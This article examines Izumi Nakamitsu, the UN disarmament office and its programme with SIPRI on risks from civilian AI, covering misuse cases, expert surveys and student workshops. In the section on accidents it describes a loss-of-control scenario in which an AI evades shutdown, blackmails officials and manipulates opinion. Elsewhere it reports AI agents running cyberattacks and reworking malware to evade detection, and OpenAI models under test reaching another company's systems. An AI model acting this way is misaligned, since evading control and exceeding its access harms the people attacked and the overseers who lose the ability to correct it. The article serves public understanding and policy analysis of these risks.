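# Izumi Nakamitsu on Responsible Innovation and the Dual-Use Risks of Civilian AI

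## Who is Izumi Nakamitsu, and why does civilian AI concern a disarmament office?

Izumi Nakamitsu, born in Tokyo in 1963, is the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, its most senior official for limiting and abolishing weapons. She took up the post on 1 May 2017, according to the biography in XPRIZE's *Making Sure AI is Harnessed for Good*, after a career spent mostly on refugees, peacekeeping and crisis response. In *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and Global Peace and Security* (Nakamitsu 2019), she told her interviewers, "I am not a technologist." She still held the post on 19 October 2026, when Newsweek Japan's *核兵器は「究極の安全保障」なのか*, an interview about nuclear weapons, gave her the same title. António Guterres, the Secretary-General who appointed her, leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will decide whether she stays.

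Nakamitsu heads the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), part of the UN Secretariat. The office advises the Secretary-General and member states, brings people together, supports negotiations and runs courses. It has no power over companies, so it cannot inspect an AI developer, fine one or order it to withhold a product. Only governments can do that, alone or by treaty. Consistent with those limits, Nakamitsu (2025), in *Remarks at Launch of the First Report of the Global Commission*, delivered at an event on military AI in October 2025, "encouraged" the commission to put its recommendations into practice and "urged" states to take some of them up at the UN.

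Civilian AI includes chatbots, drug-discovery software and delivery drones. Nakamitsu argues that people can turn AI built for peaceful purposes against peace and security, and that companies and universities therefore have a part in disarmament. Since 2023 UNODA has acted on this through an EU-funded programme, run with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that teaches AI students and developers to foresee such harm. Much of the detailed reasoning comes from the programme's main research report, *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025). Charles Ovink works at UNODA, but the three wrote in their own names, and their conclusions are not Nakamitsu's or her office's.

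### Civilian AI, dual-use and responsible innovation

Civilian AI is AI that companies, universities or civil society groups research, develop or deploy for non-military purposes. A phone app that translates menus is one example. If the company that makes the app also builds a targeting system for an army, that system is not civilian AI, because its purpose is military. Boulanin and colleagues use the term "civilian AI community" to mean everyone in business, academia and civil society who helps research, build or deploy civilian AI.

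"Dual-use" has a narrow and a broad sense. The US Office of Technology Assessment, a former advisory body to Congress, coined the term in the 1990s for technologies that underlie weapons of mass destruction and have peaceful uses. Export control officials still use it in roughly that narrow sense, for anything with both civilian and military uses, such as a camera drone that can follow a cyclist or a soldier. In the broad sense, which Boulanin and colleagues take from a 2010 article by John Forge, a technology is dual-use if it has a good or harmless intended use and a possible harmful use that its developers did not intend. That harmful use need not be military. For example, a program that clones voices for audiobooks is dual-use in this sense because a campaign operative can use it to fake a rival's voice.

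The broad sense covers cyberattacks and political manipulation, which a disarmament office has reason to care about. But it also covers nearly all software, which makes the argument easier to attack.

Responsible innovation is the practice of identifying, evaluating and reducing the possible harms of research or a product during development. For example, the makers of the voice-cloning program could ask before release who might abuse it, and then let customers clone a voice only after its owner has recorded consent. Boulanin and colleagues stress that the practice should also catch risks outside the developers' "immediate frame of reference". They credit it with lowering the likelihood or scale of harm, but not with preventing harm entirely.

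### The argument and its premises

Nakamitsu's case is spread over essays, speeches and interviews, most of them mainly about something else. Put together, it runs like this:

1. Private companies and researchers, more than armies, drive the technology.
2. People can divert tools made for peaceful ends to harmful ones.
3. Some of the resulting harms reach international security, because they involve prohibited weapons, terrorism or hostile acts between states.
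4. The same technology does a great deal of good, so the UN should not hold research back in order to prevent misuse.
5. The people who build civilian AI are often unaware of the danger, and they are well placed to reduce it. (This premise comes from UNODA, not from Nakamitsu.)

If all five hold, disarmament policy has to reach developers while they are still developing the technology, without stifling it.

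Nakamitsu published her first essay on AI, *Making Sure Artificial intelligence is Harnessed for Good*, on 18 April 2018. It appeared with XPRIZE, a foundation that runs technology competitions, and was reprinted by AI for Good, a platform of the UN's telecommunication agency. She admitted in it that she had not been "well-versed in the nuances of AI" when she took office, and credited a June 2017 summit in Geneva with showing her how much was at stake. Her opening examples were dynamite and the airplane, inventions that people put to unintended and destructive use. She wrote that new technologies, including AI, could likewise "be repurposed for malicious ends".

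Most of the dangers the essay describes involve armed forces: autonomous weapons, command systems, possibly nuclear arsenals. It discusses civilian AI in only a few sentences, but they contain much of the later argument. She wrote that the private sector is "a key driver" of the technology, and that many leading companies had already said they feared others would weaponise or repurpose their advances. Terrorist groups were getting better at using technology for drone attacks and online recruiting. She did not settle on a remedy, but asked for proper consideration of the options, from industry codes of conduct through transparency measures to binding treaties.

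### Responsible innovation enters UN disarmament policy

A month later, in May 2018, Guterres published his agenda for disarmament, *Securing Our Common Future*. By Nakamitsu's account, it warned that many technological developments were making it easier, at an accelerating pace, to design and acquire new weapon technologies with unclear or potentially dangerous applications. It also emphasized responsible innovation and the responsible dissemination of scientific knowledge, which Guterres intended to promote by working with scientists, engineers and industry. The agenda brought the idea of responsible innovation into UN disarmament policy. This was unusual because disarmament is normally handled between states.

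Nakamitsu pointed to an older model in biology and chemistry, where similar discussions over many years had produced voluntary codes of conduct and codes of ethics. These include the Hague Ethical Guidelines, which chemists drew up within the framework of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The comparison is somewhat too favourable to AI, because the chemists' guidelines are backed by a treaty that bans chemical weapons outright and gives inspectors access to civilian plants. AI developers have no such treaty behind them, so preventing misuse depends more on a voluntary code.

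She gave this account in a December 2018 interview, which the Journal of International Affairs published the following January. In her clearest statement of restraint, she said in the same interview that the UN "is not interested in hampering scientific investigation and innovation", because the world needs these technologies to meet its development goals. She saw the task as managing the bad effects without holding back social and economic progress.

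The interview also has her fullest list of harms that reach international security. Synthetic biology could "lower barriers to prohibited weapons". Additive manufacturing (3D printing) could help to spread controlled weapons-related items. Cyber operations could let states commit hostile acts that fall short of an armed attack. These are good examples of civilian technology going wrong, but she did not present any of them as a case of AI. When she discussed AI itself, she talked about autonomous weapons. Adding civilian AI to the list is a reasonable extension of what she said, but she did not add it herself in that interview.

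Her 2019 texts are equally general. In Berlin that March, she spoke of "a growing sense of unease" about the speed of technological change (Nakamitsu, 2019, *Countering Challenges Affecting Disarmament, Arms Control and Non-Proliferation*). In October, she cited the battlefields of the First World War as an example of what happens when weapons advance faster than the rules for their use (Nakamitsu, 2019, *The Role of Emerging Technologies in Military Conflicts*).

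By December 2023, Nakamitsu had taken a bolder line on regulation. The notes to a podcast episode on military AI, *Izumi Nakamitsu on Exploring the Geopolitics of Technology* (Bhandari and Nakamitsu, 2023), record the view that companies have a role in governing the technology because most of it comes out of private research and development. In 2018 her position was that the UN should avoid hampering innovation. The notes go further, saying that regulation with a sound empirical basis could speed innovation up because customers would adopt the systems faster, and that a lack of rules could lead to bad outcomes that set the industry back. This prediction about incentives concerns military systems. It may well carry over to civilian ones, but a general who wants assurance before buying is in a different position from a student who downloads a free model.

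Nakamitsu's October 2025 speech comes closest to addressing civilian AI. At the launch of a report on responsible military AI, she repeated a recommendation from Guterres's own report on military AI that states look closely at the "increasingly blurred lines" between civilian AI developments and their potential military applications.

The most recent statement is a Japanese-language article in Newsweek Japan, *AIは戦争をどう変えるのか* ("How Will AI Change War?"), based on an interview she gave on 21 September 2026. The magazine describes her as strongly alarmed that AI is advancing so fast just as rivalry between the great powers is making the world less secure. Here too the main subject is weapons that choose their own targets.

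Nakamitsu has made the general argument about misuse several times since 2018. The more specific argument, about the people who build civilian AI, comes from her office. UNODA's *Supporting AI practitioners in addressing critical risks* (2025) states that people can repurpose even AI "intended solely for civilian use" for disinformation campaigns, cyberattacks or terrorist operations. It adds that many in the civilian AI community do not realise this, and that their position in the development process lets them reduce the danger early. UNODA's *Doing Innovation Responsibly* likewise describes the technical community as often unaware, "under-engaged", or unsure of its role.

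It is hard to say how unaware civilian AI developers are. The closest evidence is in the report by Boulanin and colleagues, who consulted small and medium-sized companies and commonly heard that dual-use concerns were rarely a top priority. A company can know about a risk and still rank it low. If that is usually the case, teaching companies about the risks will not change much on its own.

### Two sets of talks and the space between them

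Another reason for a disarmament office to take up civilian AI is that diplomats have divided the subject in a way that leaves part of it out.

States party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and formally since 2017. According to SIPRI's yearbook, policymakers have paid growing attention to military AI more widely since 2023, at the UN and at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Boulanin and colleagues describe the treaty talks and the REAIM summits as "laser-focused" on AI in the military domain.

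The Global Digital Compact is an agreement on digital technology, including AI, that the UN General Assembly adopted in 2024. It did not cover military uses of AI. Boulanin and colleagues report that the negotiators therefore largely left out how someone could weaponise civilian advances.

A university group might publish software for recognising and following people in video, intending it for rescue teams. The digital talks would deal with the software's effects on privacy or jobs, and the treaty talks would deal with the weapon if an army later built the software into one. Neither is well suited to addressing the moment of publication, when the researchers could still have held back a component or restricted access.

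The division is less strict than it was, and the UN's civilian work on AI now covers misuse. The Security Council held an open debate on AI in September 2025, which Nakamitsu credited with raising awareness of risks that span the usual categories. According to a UN timeline, the organisation's new scientific panel on AI warned in June 2026 of catastrophic harm from AI, "either on its own or due to malicious users". The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance followed in July.

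The UN is also working on military AI, though UNODA is not leading that work. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), a separate body in Geneva, announced a forum on military AI in October 2026, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). UNIDIR is also drafting voluntary guidelines for industry and starting work on the misuse of AI by armed groups. Its head, Robin Geiss, explained the guidelines by saying that company decisions determine whether military systems are reliable and lawful, so the guidelines seem meant mainly for firms with a stake in defence. The work on armed groups is closer to Nakamitsu's concern, since such groups presumably rely on products that anyone can get.

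### Can't people misuse any technology?

Civilian technologies in general can be misused, as Nakamitsu acknowledges with her opening examples of dynamite and the airplane. The objection is that this fact is too general to give a disarmament office a reason to take an interest in AI in particular. Boulanin and colleagues raise the objection themselves by comparing programmers with car designers. About ten years ago, Toyota found that its pick-up trucks had become the favourite vehicles of the terrorist organisation ISIS, but few people concluded that car designers needed training in international security. Boulanin and colleagues ask why programmers should need it.

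They reply that AI differs in three respects. First, it has lowered the barrier to entry for some sophisticated kinds of harm, so a person who cannot write code can now mount a cyberattack, and almost anyone with time and ill will can make a convincing fake recording. Second, it lets malicious actors work at a much larger scale, producing more propaganda faster and researching potential victims more quickly. Third, it might bring new ways of doing harm. They cite an experiment in which researchers showed that generative AI could help design new toxic molecules.

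Lower barriers do not fully distinguish AI from the truck, because a cheap, sturdy pick-up also gives a militia something that once took an army's budget. But the truck's driver still has to know how to fight, whereas a language model can stand in for some of the expertise that an attacker lacks. Nakamitsu raised the same worry about synthetic biology in 2018.

The argument about scale is stronger than the argument about new kinds of harm. Sending another thousand fake messages costs almost nothing and can reach many countries at once, while each extra truck costs about as much as the last and has to cross a border. The argument about new kinds of harm is more tentative, as the word "might" indicates, because the molecule study was a demonstration by researchers and nobody was attacked.

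The objection that anyone can misuse anything would also count against monitoring industrial chemicals. Many of these have innocent uses, but states still decided that some needed monitoring because of what people could make from them. That decision depended on how bad the misuse could be and whether someone early in the supply chain could do anything about it.

The truck comparison is more awkward for Nakamitsu's side on that last point. Lower barriers, larger scale and new harms are all reasons to worry about misuse, but they don't show that developers can prevent it. Boulanin and colleagues themselves cite DJI, the leading maker of commercial drones, which has publicly and unequivocally opposed the use of its products as weapons. Fighters have still used them on a massive scale, above all in Ukraine. A statement after the sale is a weak measure, and responsible innovation is supposed to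 start much earlier, at the design stage. But it is harder to say whether DJI could have designed a drone that farmers would buy and soldiers could not use.

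## How can civilian AI harm international peace and security?

Soldiers deliberately put DJI's drones to military use. Boulanin and colleagues call this misuse, one of three pathways they identify from a peaceful product to international harm. The other two, accidental risk and structural risk, don't require anyone to intend harm.

Chatbots offer an example of each of the three kinds of harm. If a criminal uses a chatbot to extort money from a hospital, that is misuse. If its wrong answers spread until people no longer believe true ones, that is an accident, because the company only meant to inform people. If chatbots in general put so many people out of work that a country becomes unstable, the harm is structural, and no single user or product caused it. These categories come from a 2019 article by Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe.

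### Misuse in war, crime and politics

Drones are the simplest case of civilian AI causing international harm, because the product itself ends up on the battlefield. Manufacturers build drones for farmers and photographers, and increasingly add AI that lets a drone steer itself and follow a person or an object. Those features are just as useful to armies.

Misuse means a use that the makers did not intend and would find undesirable or harmful. Oddly, this means that a Ukrainian soldier who flies a DJI drone to defend a village is misusing it in the same sense as a soldier who flies one to attack the village. This definition may be enough for a company, but a disarmament office also has to ask who is using the product and against whom.

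In the best-known cyber case, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reported in August 2025 that criminals had used its coding tool to steal personal data and demand money for it. They let the software make some of the decisions, including which data to take and how much money to demand. The Japan Times (2025) reported at least 17 victims, including government bodies, health care providers and emergency services. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in cryptocurrency.

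Extortion is normally a police matter, and this case is hardly a threat to international peace. Boulanin and colleagues worry more that it shows how AI lowers the barrier to entry. States could also gain from AI, and one apparently had done so by 2026.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. One was an espionage campaign whose targets and methods fit Russian state hackers. The attackers went after more than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies and defence companies, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the development software for a drone's vision system. They also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. According to Anthropic, the attackers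 used AI at every stage, and their AI agents reworked the malicious software whenever security products detected it, so each new detection protected defenders for less time than it used to.

In this case, a civilian product helped a suspected state service spy on a country at war and steal military technology. No other case from 2025 or 2026 described here connects a chatbot company's product so directly to an armed conflict. It is less clear how much the AI added, because state hackers were stealing defence secrets long before Claude existed. Anthropic is also reporting on its own product, and says it picked notable cases rather than typical ones. In July 2026, Microsoft published its own account of one of the campaign's methods. That account is good evidence that the attacks happened, but not of what AI contributed to them.

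The standard example in politics is Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election. Two days before the vote, a fake recording appeared online in which Michal Šimečka, the leading pro-European candidate, seemed to discuss electoral fraud with a prominent journalist. Both quickly denied that it was real, but the country was in its pre-election "silence period", when the media may not discuss the campaign, and the recording went viral. Robert Fico, who had promised to end military support for Ukraine, won. Nobody has firmly established that Russia was involved in the fake. If the recording did swing the election, it also reduced Slovakia's help for Ukraine during the war.

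*The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation*, a paper written in early 2024, argues that the recording played a key part in mobilising disenchanted voters, but acknowledges that its analysis is speculative. In *Beyond the deepfake hype*, De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) find this explanation too simple. Pro-Kremlin websites had been active in Slovakia since at least 2010. Before the election, only 18 per cent of Slovaks trusted their government, and more than half believed false stories about election manipulation.

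Much of the speculation started from exit polls that had shown Šimečka ahead. De Nadal and Jančárik point out that Fico's more distrustful supporters were unwilling to talk to pollsters. Besides, exit polls ask people how they have just voted, so they would already include any votes that the recording had changed. The recording may have changed some votes, but the gap between the exit polls and the result is not evidence that it did.

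Such fakes can still do harm. Prominent politicians shared the recording, and it seems to have circulated widely on pro-Fico channels on the messaging app Telegram, where researchers struggle to measure how far content spreads.

The evidence from 2026 is more detailed and also suggests a modest role for AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October, describes a Russian campaign that aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. The operators set up a fake research centre and hired local people. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that these people apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators also used ChatGPT to forge “leaked” documents. Some of their false claims spread far enough to prompt official denials.

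In one campaign described in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators wrote that they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested refusing entry to people who professed support for Bandera. OpenAI called the campaign the widest-reaching influence operation it had yet seen.

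A hoax in a Peruvian school had reached Polish politics, but mainly through impersonation rather than AI. The Russians mainly used ChatGPT to write progress reports for their superiors, which helped get them caught. AI seems to have mattered more to a separate Iranian operation, which placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets under the names of seven invented journalists. Darren Linvill, who studies such campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago the Iranians would have struggled far more to write articles that legitimate outlets would publish. The same operation's social media comments drew little attention. OpenAI, quoted by Antoniuk, concluded that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

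Other cases from the year are smaller. In August, OpenAI reported that it had banned Russian accounts promoting a self-described expert community in Israel, whose website carried copied academic work and an index favourable to Russia. The operation reached relatively few people. In June, OpenAI described accounts, probably Chinese, that posted comments blaming AI data centres for families' electricity bills. In February, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), ChatGPT declined to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. States plainly want to use these products for political manipulation, but there is little evidence yet that they have changed an election or a government's policy this way.

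### Accidents, including products that work as intended

A technology can cause accidental harm when it fails. When a chatbot invents a fact or a self-driving car crashes, the consequences may be serious for the people involved but rarely affect international security. Boulanin and colleagues make an exception for information, where small errors can add up.

Their scenario starts with chatbots filling the internet with inaccuracies. People find it harder to tell what is true, and they trust official information less. Then a cyberattack paralyses a large part of the economy. The public blames a foreign state before anyone knows who did it, politicians call for retaliation, and the government cannot persuade people to wait for the evidence. Each step is believable, and the first is already happening. But the scenario requires many steps. A government can also lose its citizens' trust without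 any help from AI, as Slovakia's had.

A technology can also do accidental harm when it works as intended. Social media companies' recommendation systems showed people what interested them, as they were designed to do, but in the view of Boulanin and colleagues they deepened political polarisation as a side effect.

The most extreme scenario of this type is loss of control, in which developers make AI systems steadily more capable and a system whose goals differ from theirs evades attempts to limit it or shut it down. It might take over critical infrastructure and blackmail officials, or manipulate public opinion so that governments make choices that serve its goals. The harm could be global, which is why people who take the scenario seriously want the United States and China to cooperate on AI safety. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, has warned that loss of control is becoming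 more plausible, though many others in the field find it highly implausible.

### Structural risk

Structural risk is the hardest to pin on any product. Boulanin and colleagues describe four versions.

Very capable AI could put many people out of work quickly, which might bring unrest and more antagonistic politics. The countries with the best systems could also pull ahead in science and then in weapons. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and two co-authors have compared the destabilising power of such AI to that of nuclear weapons, a comparison many in the field dispute.

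Another risk is "human enfeeblement". People who hand more and more of their thinking to AI may lose the ability to judge for themselves. A hostile state that could influence the AI's advice could then influence the people who rely on it.

A third risk comes from building and running AI, which requires minerals, water and energy for data centres and people to label data for the models. Much of the mining and labelling takes place in the Global South (broadly, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America), where environmental and labour protections are often weak. The resulting damage can contribute to unrest and conflicts over land or water.

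The last risk concerns who gets access to advanced AI. Open release could help armed groups and rival militaries, while restrictions could push excluded countries to exert power in other ways. This risk has the firmest evidence, because governments are already acting on it. The United States restricted China's access to certain AI chips, and China's responses included a UN General Assembly resolution criticising multilateral export controls.

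### What the programme's experts feared most

During the programme's dialogues, Boulanin and colleagues asked experts from government, academia, civil society and industry to rate their concern about misuse in three domains, from 0 (lowest) to 5 (highest). They also asked whether generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, had been game-changing in each domain by introducing new threats, or had mainly expanded existing threats or changed their character.

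| Domain | Ratings of concern | Mean | Introduces new threats | Mainly expands existing ones | Changes their character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | fourteen 5s, one 3 | 4.9 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Cyber | nine 5s, three 4s, three 3s | 4.4 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Physical | one 5, nine 4s, three 3s, one 2 | 3.7 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

These experts were more worried about political misuse than about physical attacks. They were also more likely to call generative AI game-changing in the cyber and political domains than in the physical domain, where only three of eleven did.

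Little more can be concluded from these numbers, because at most 15 people answered any of the questions and the organisers had invited them. The means describe the participants' views, not those of experts in general. One person accounts for the difference between nine "game-changing" answers and eight. The political question also covered surveillance and persuasion as well as deception, so a respondent could have answered 5 without fearing another case like the Slovak recording.

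A rating of "concern" also mixes how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Someone could give political misuse a 5 because it happens all the time and physical attack a 3 because it is rare, yet still think that one successful biological attack would do more harm than all fake recordings combined. The 2026 cases fit the experts' order in how often states attempt each kind of misuse, but the cyber cases provide stronger evidence of actual damage than the political ones.

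### Disagreements about weapons and loss of control

Boulanin and colleagues found broad agreement that people will misuse AI. Experts disagree about how much harm this will cause, most sharply over biological weapons. AI researchers tend to be very worried that models could supply the knowledge needed to design, obtain and use these weapons. Biosecurity specialists are more likely to reply that knowledge is only one obstacle. An attacker also needs intent, money and practical ability, and past state programmes showed that such weapons are neither easy nor cheap to make.

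Both sides can cite the toxic-molecule experiment, which concerned chemical weapons, in support of their view. In a personal essay for the Indian think tank ORF, Charles Ovink of UNODA describes how researchers took a model meant to keep toxic compounds out of new medicines and adapted it to look for them. It suggested 40,000 molecules in six hours. That is alarming if attackers lack ideas, but the list gets them little closer to a weapon if they lack materials and laboratory skill. Boulanin and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to familiarity, since AI experts notice what is new about the models, while weapons experts compare them with earlier technologies that also caused alarm.

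Anthropic lists biological misuse among the activity it disrupted in 2026, so the worry about intent has some basis. Attempts alone do not show whether a model's help would get anyone past the practical obstacles, which is what the two groups disagree about.

People disagree more about accidental and structural risks, because experts dispute how likely they are as well as how severe they would be. In the ORF essay, Ovink complained that prominent warnings about AI dwelt on hypothetical dangers from human-level machines while the misuse of existing systems got too little attention. Boulanin and colleagues observe that fears about loss of control and mass job replacement come mostly from experts and organisations in the Global North. People from the Global South, or who study AI's effects there, more often stress the inequality and the social and ecological damage that AI is causing now.

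The dispute over which AI risks to prioritize is partly about money. By some accounts, funders such as Open Philanthropy put $110–130 million into work on speculative existential risks in 2024, and critics say this drew researchers away from immediate harms such as biased algorithms. Boulanin and colleagues respond that risk management is not a zero-sum game. This is true of some safeguards, since testing a model before release can show both whether it tends to evade control and whether it will help criminals, but it is less true of grants and researchers' time, which are limited.

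The case for setting loss of control aside has weakened since the 2025 report. The report cited experts, including Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who expected progress to slow because of shortages of training data and computing power, or because language models were too unreliable. Progress did not slow in 2026. In the cyber cases that Anthropic studied, lone operators sustained campaigns against many victims, which would have taken many skilled people a year earlier. AI carried out or coordinated the attack in most of these operations. In July, OpenAI models under test reached another company's systems. The seriousness of the incident was still in dispute when *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) covered it.

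Faster progress removes one of the main reasons for postponing the question of whether anyone will lose control of a superintelligent system, though it does not prove that anyone will.

The 2025 report also argued that even rapid advances would take decades to transform economies, because regulation, habit and organisational inertia slow the spread of any technology. That may still be true of hospitals and ministries, but criminals and spies face fewer such obstacles. Anthropic first documented a way of running largely autonomous attacks in November 2025, in one suspected state campaign, and found that it had spread within a year to every class of attacker it investigated.

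## What did the UNODA–SIPRI programme do?

EU governments agreed to fund the programme on 18 November 2022, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their examples of misuse were deepfakes for disinformation campaigns and the hobby drones that ISIS had armed in Syria, both of which predated ChatGPT. When the first students met a year later, the kind of AI that most worried their teachers was publicly available online.

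### From military AI to civilian AI

The programme grew out of research on military AI. In a 2020 study for SIPRI, Boulanin and Brockmann recommended ways for arms control specialists to work with universities and companies on its risks, building on existing responsible-AI initiatives and export control systems. UNODA had also run small pilot projects to get science and engineering students thinking about the wider effects of their work. SIPRI's *Responsible innovation in AI for peace and security* cites Guterres's 2018 endorsement of responsible innovation as a precedent.

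The European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, put the project to member states in October 2022, and by then the subject had become civilian AI. Its *Promoting Responsible Innovation in AI for Peace and Security* (2022) explains why the misuse of civilian AI is hard to control. Algorithms and data change quickly, and because they are intangible, customs officers can't stop them as they can centrifuge parts. Private companies lead the research and want to protect what they own, and people with the skill to repurpose the technology live all over the world. The service proposed self-governance by the people who build the technology, starting with students.

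The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on Union support for the implementation of a project* (2022) set the budget at €1,782,285.71 for 36 months. The programme aimed to get the civilian AI community more involved in reducing the risk that "irresponsible actors" would divert and misuse its work. It would explain how choices made while developing and releasing AI affect that risk, promote methods of responsible innovation, and put civilian developers in touch with arms control specialists. The Council ruled out any new standards, principles or regulation, so the programme was limited to teaching, research and persuasion.

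The European External Action Service expected students to leave the workshops able to use and promote the methods, and teachers to be able to copy the activities in their own courses. It also hoped for a network of teachers and students that would outlast the funding and give governments technical help, for instance in the treaty talks on autonomous weapons.

### What Nakamitsu did and what her staff did

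The Council made UNODA responsible for carrying out the project, with support from SIPRI. The "High Representative" the decision puts in overall charge is the EU's foreign policy chief, not Nakamitsu.

Nakamitsu led the office that ran the programme, but UNODA's published accounts of the events name her staff and not her. They mention Charles Ovink most often, a UNODA official who worked on the programme with Vincent Boulanin and Jules Palayer of SIPRI. Her deputy, Adedeji Ebo, took part in a dialogue with AI researchers and students in May 2025, and another senior official, Radha Day, helped open a panel at the UN in October 2024. Nakamitsu may have argued for the programme inside the UN, but there is no sign that she designed or taught any of it, so it is better evidence of her office's priorities than of her own thinking.

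A board of six outside experts, most of them professors of computer science or robotics, advised the programme. According to UNODA's *Promoting Responsible Innovation in Artificial Intelligence for Peace and Security*, the board made no final decisions.

### Inside a student workshop

The workshops were for master's and doctoral students in AI, robotics and related subjects. Students applied to the Brussels workshop through an online form. UNODA and SIPRI selected them for their motivation, while also seeking a mix of regions, genders, disciplines and career plans. Applicants did not need to know anything about AI ethics or international security. The programme paid for travel and lodging, set no homework, and gave everyone who finished a UN certificate.

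Each workshop lasted two days and began with the basics. According to one participant in the Malmö workshop, students learned two definitions of peace: the absence of conflict, and a society in which people enjoy dignity, equality and safety. They also learned to judge a risk by how likely it is and how much harm it would do, and to sort risks into misuse, accidents and structural effects. The funding decision covered only misuse, so the first workshop already went beyond the programme's mandate.

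The broader definition of peace covers a wide range of harms. In the participant's account, one example of an accidental risk is a recruiting system that unfairly rejects some groups of applicants. This is a real harm and a good topic for an ethics class, but if it counts as a threat to peace and security, so does most bad software. A student could learn AI ethics well and still have only a vague idea of a disarmament office's purpose.

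The students also compared ways of governing technology. Treaties are hard to agree on and change, but they have a large effect once in force. Self-regulation is quick and flexible but has a small effect. This comparison was awkward for the programme because its funders had chosen self-governance as the remedy.

In Tallinn, the organisers combined seminars with live polls and exercises in "red-teaming" and "blue-teaming", in which a red team looks for ways to misuse a technology and a blue team looks for safeguards. If the technology were software that plans routes for drones carrying medicine, the red team might point out that the same software could guide a drone with a grenade around air defences. The blue team might answer that the company should supply routes only to registered drones, and the red team would then look for a way to fake the registration. The students also worked through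 their own risk assessments and challenged each other's ideas.

This is a sensible way to teach people who have never thought like an attacker. Its weakness is that the red team can win just by thinking of a misuse, which takes a minute. Judging whether anyone would bother, or has an easier way to do the same damage, takes expertise that participants can't gain in two days. AI researchers and biosecurity specialists still disagree about these questions for biological weapons.

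### Why UNODA planned four workshops and the report counts five

| Workshop | Dates | Participants | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malmö | 16–17 November 2023 | 24 | 17 |
| Tallinn | 14–15 February 2024 | 18 | 13 |
| Lisbon | 6–7 June 2024 | 18 | 11 |
| Brussels | 20–21 November 2024 | – | – |
| New York | 8–9 May 2025 | – | – |

UNODA's news page gives no attendance figures for the Brussels or New York workshops. UNODA had described a series of four workshops and announced Brussels as the fourth, while Boulanin and colleagues count five for graduate students. The difference probably comes from the original plan, which provided for four regional workshops and then an international one, where teachers and selected students would compare notes and improve the materials. The Council kept this arrangement in the annex it adopted, which the Polish edition of the EU's Official Journal prints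 in full (Council of the European Union's *Decyzja Rady (WPZiB) 2022/2269* (2022)). The New York meeting fits the description of the international workshop, so it is very likely the fifth.

The regional workshops also departed from the plan, which was for each to pair a university in the EU with a prominent one elsewhere, so that the series would cover Latin America and the Caribbean, North America, Africa, and Asia and the Pacific. All four took place in the EU, and UNODA names only European universities as partners. The students came from much further away, including Bangladesh, Ecuador, Iran, Syria and Viet Nam, but Egypt is the only African country UNODA lists for the first three workshops.

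Because the regional workshops were in Europe and the May 2025 meetings were in New York, participants from poorer countries generally needed visas, which became harder to get. In October 2025 UNODA asked for three more months, without more money, because it was struggling to get a diverse enough mix of participants. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/2539* (2025) extended the project to 31 March 2026. UNODA was to use the time partly for an event in the Global South for AI developers and policymakers there. There appears to be no public record of whether that event took place, or of a successor programme.

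Taking the event to the participants was a good remedy, but it came in the last months of a three-year project. A workshop in Nairobi or São Paulo in 2024 would have avoided many of the visa problems and left time to revise the materials for students there.

### Teachers, companies and diplomats

The programme also brought together people who already build AI, teach it or try to regulate it. Boulanin and colleagues count seven dialogues among experts from different sectors, two public panels, and roundtables with the private sector (six) and university teachers (four). The organisers had planned up to nine dialogues, two of them public, and up to six meetings with companies, so they held as many of both as they had intended. More than 200 experts contributed.

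Fifteen people from industry, universities, civil society and government met for two days in September 2023 for the first dialogue. They discussed which trends in AI research might threaten peace and what could be done about them. A public event in May 2024 was about what AI developers could learn from the biotechnology industry, which has dealt with dual-use research for much longer. Participants in some of the dialogues also answered the survey about political, cyber and physical misuse.

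The company roundtables were private. The planners wanted to discuss the laws that apply to AI firms around the world, how to add security risks to the checks that companies already carry out, and what might motivate companies to do so. Confidentiality probably encouraged franker answers, especially from small firms that had to admit they gave dual-use concerns little thought. It also makes it hard for outsiders to tell who attended or whether anyone changed their practices afterwards.

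The teachers' roundtable met in Lisbon on 5 June 2024, the day before the student workshop. Participants discussed how to fit the risks to peace and security into the training of AI students. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what was said but not reveal who said it. UNODA's *Responsible AI and peace and security* lists five ready-made units for teachers. One introduces AI and security, two cover how governments and others govern technology, and two cover responsible AI and its tools.

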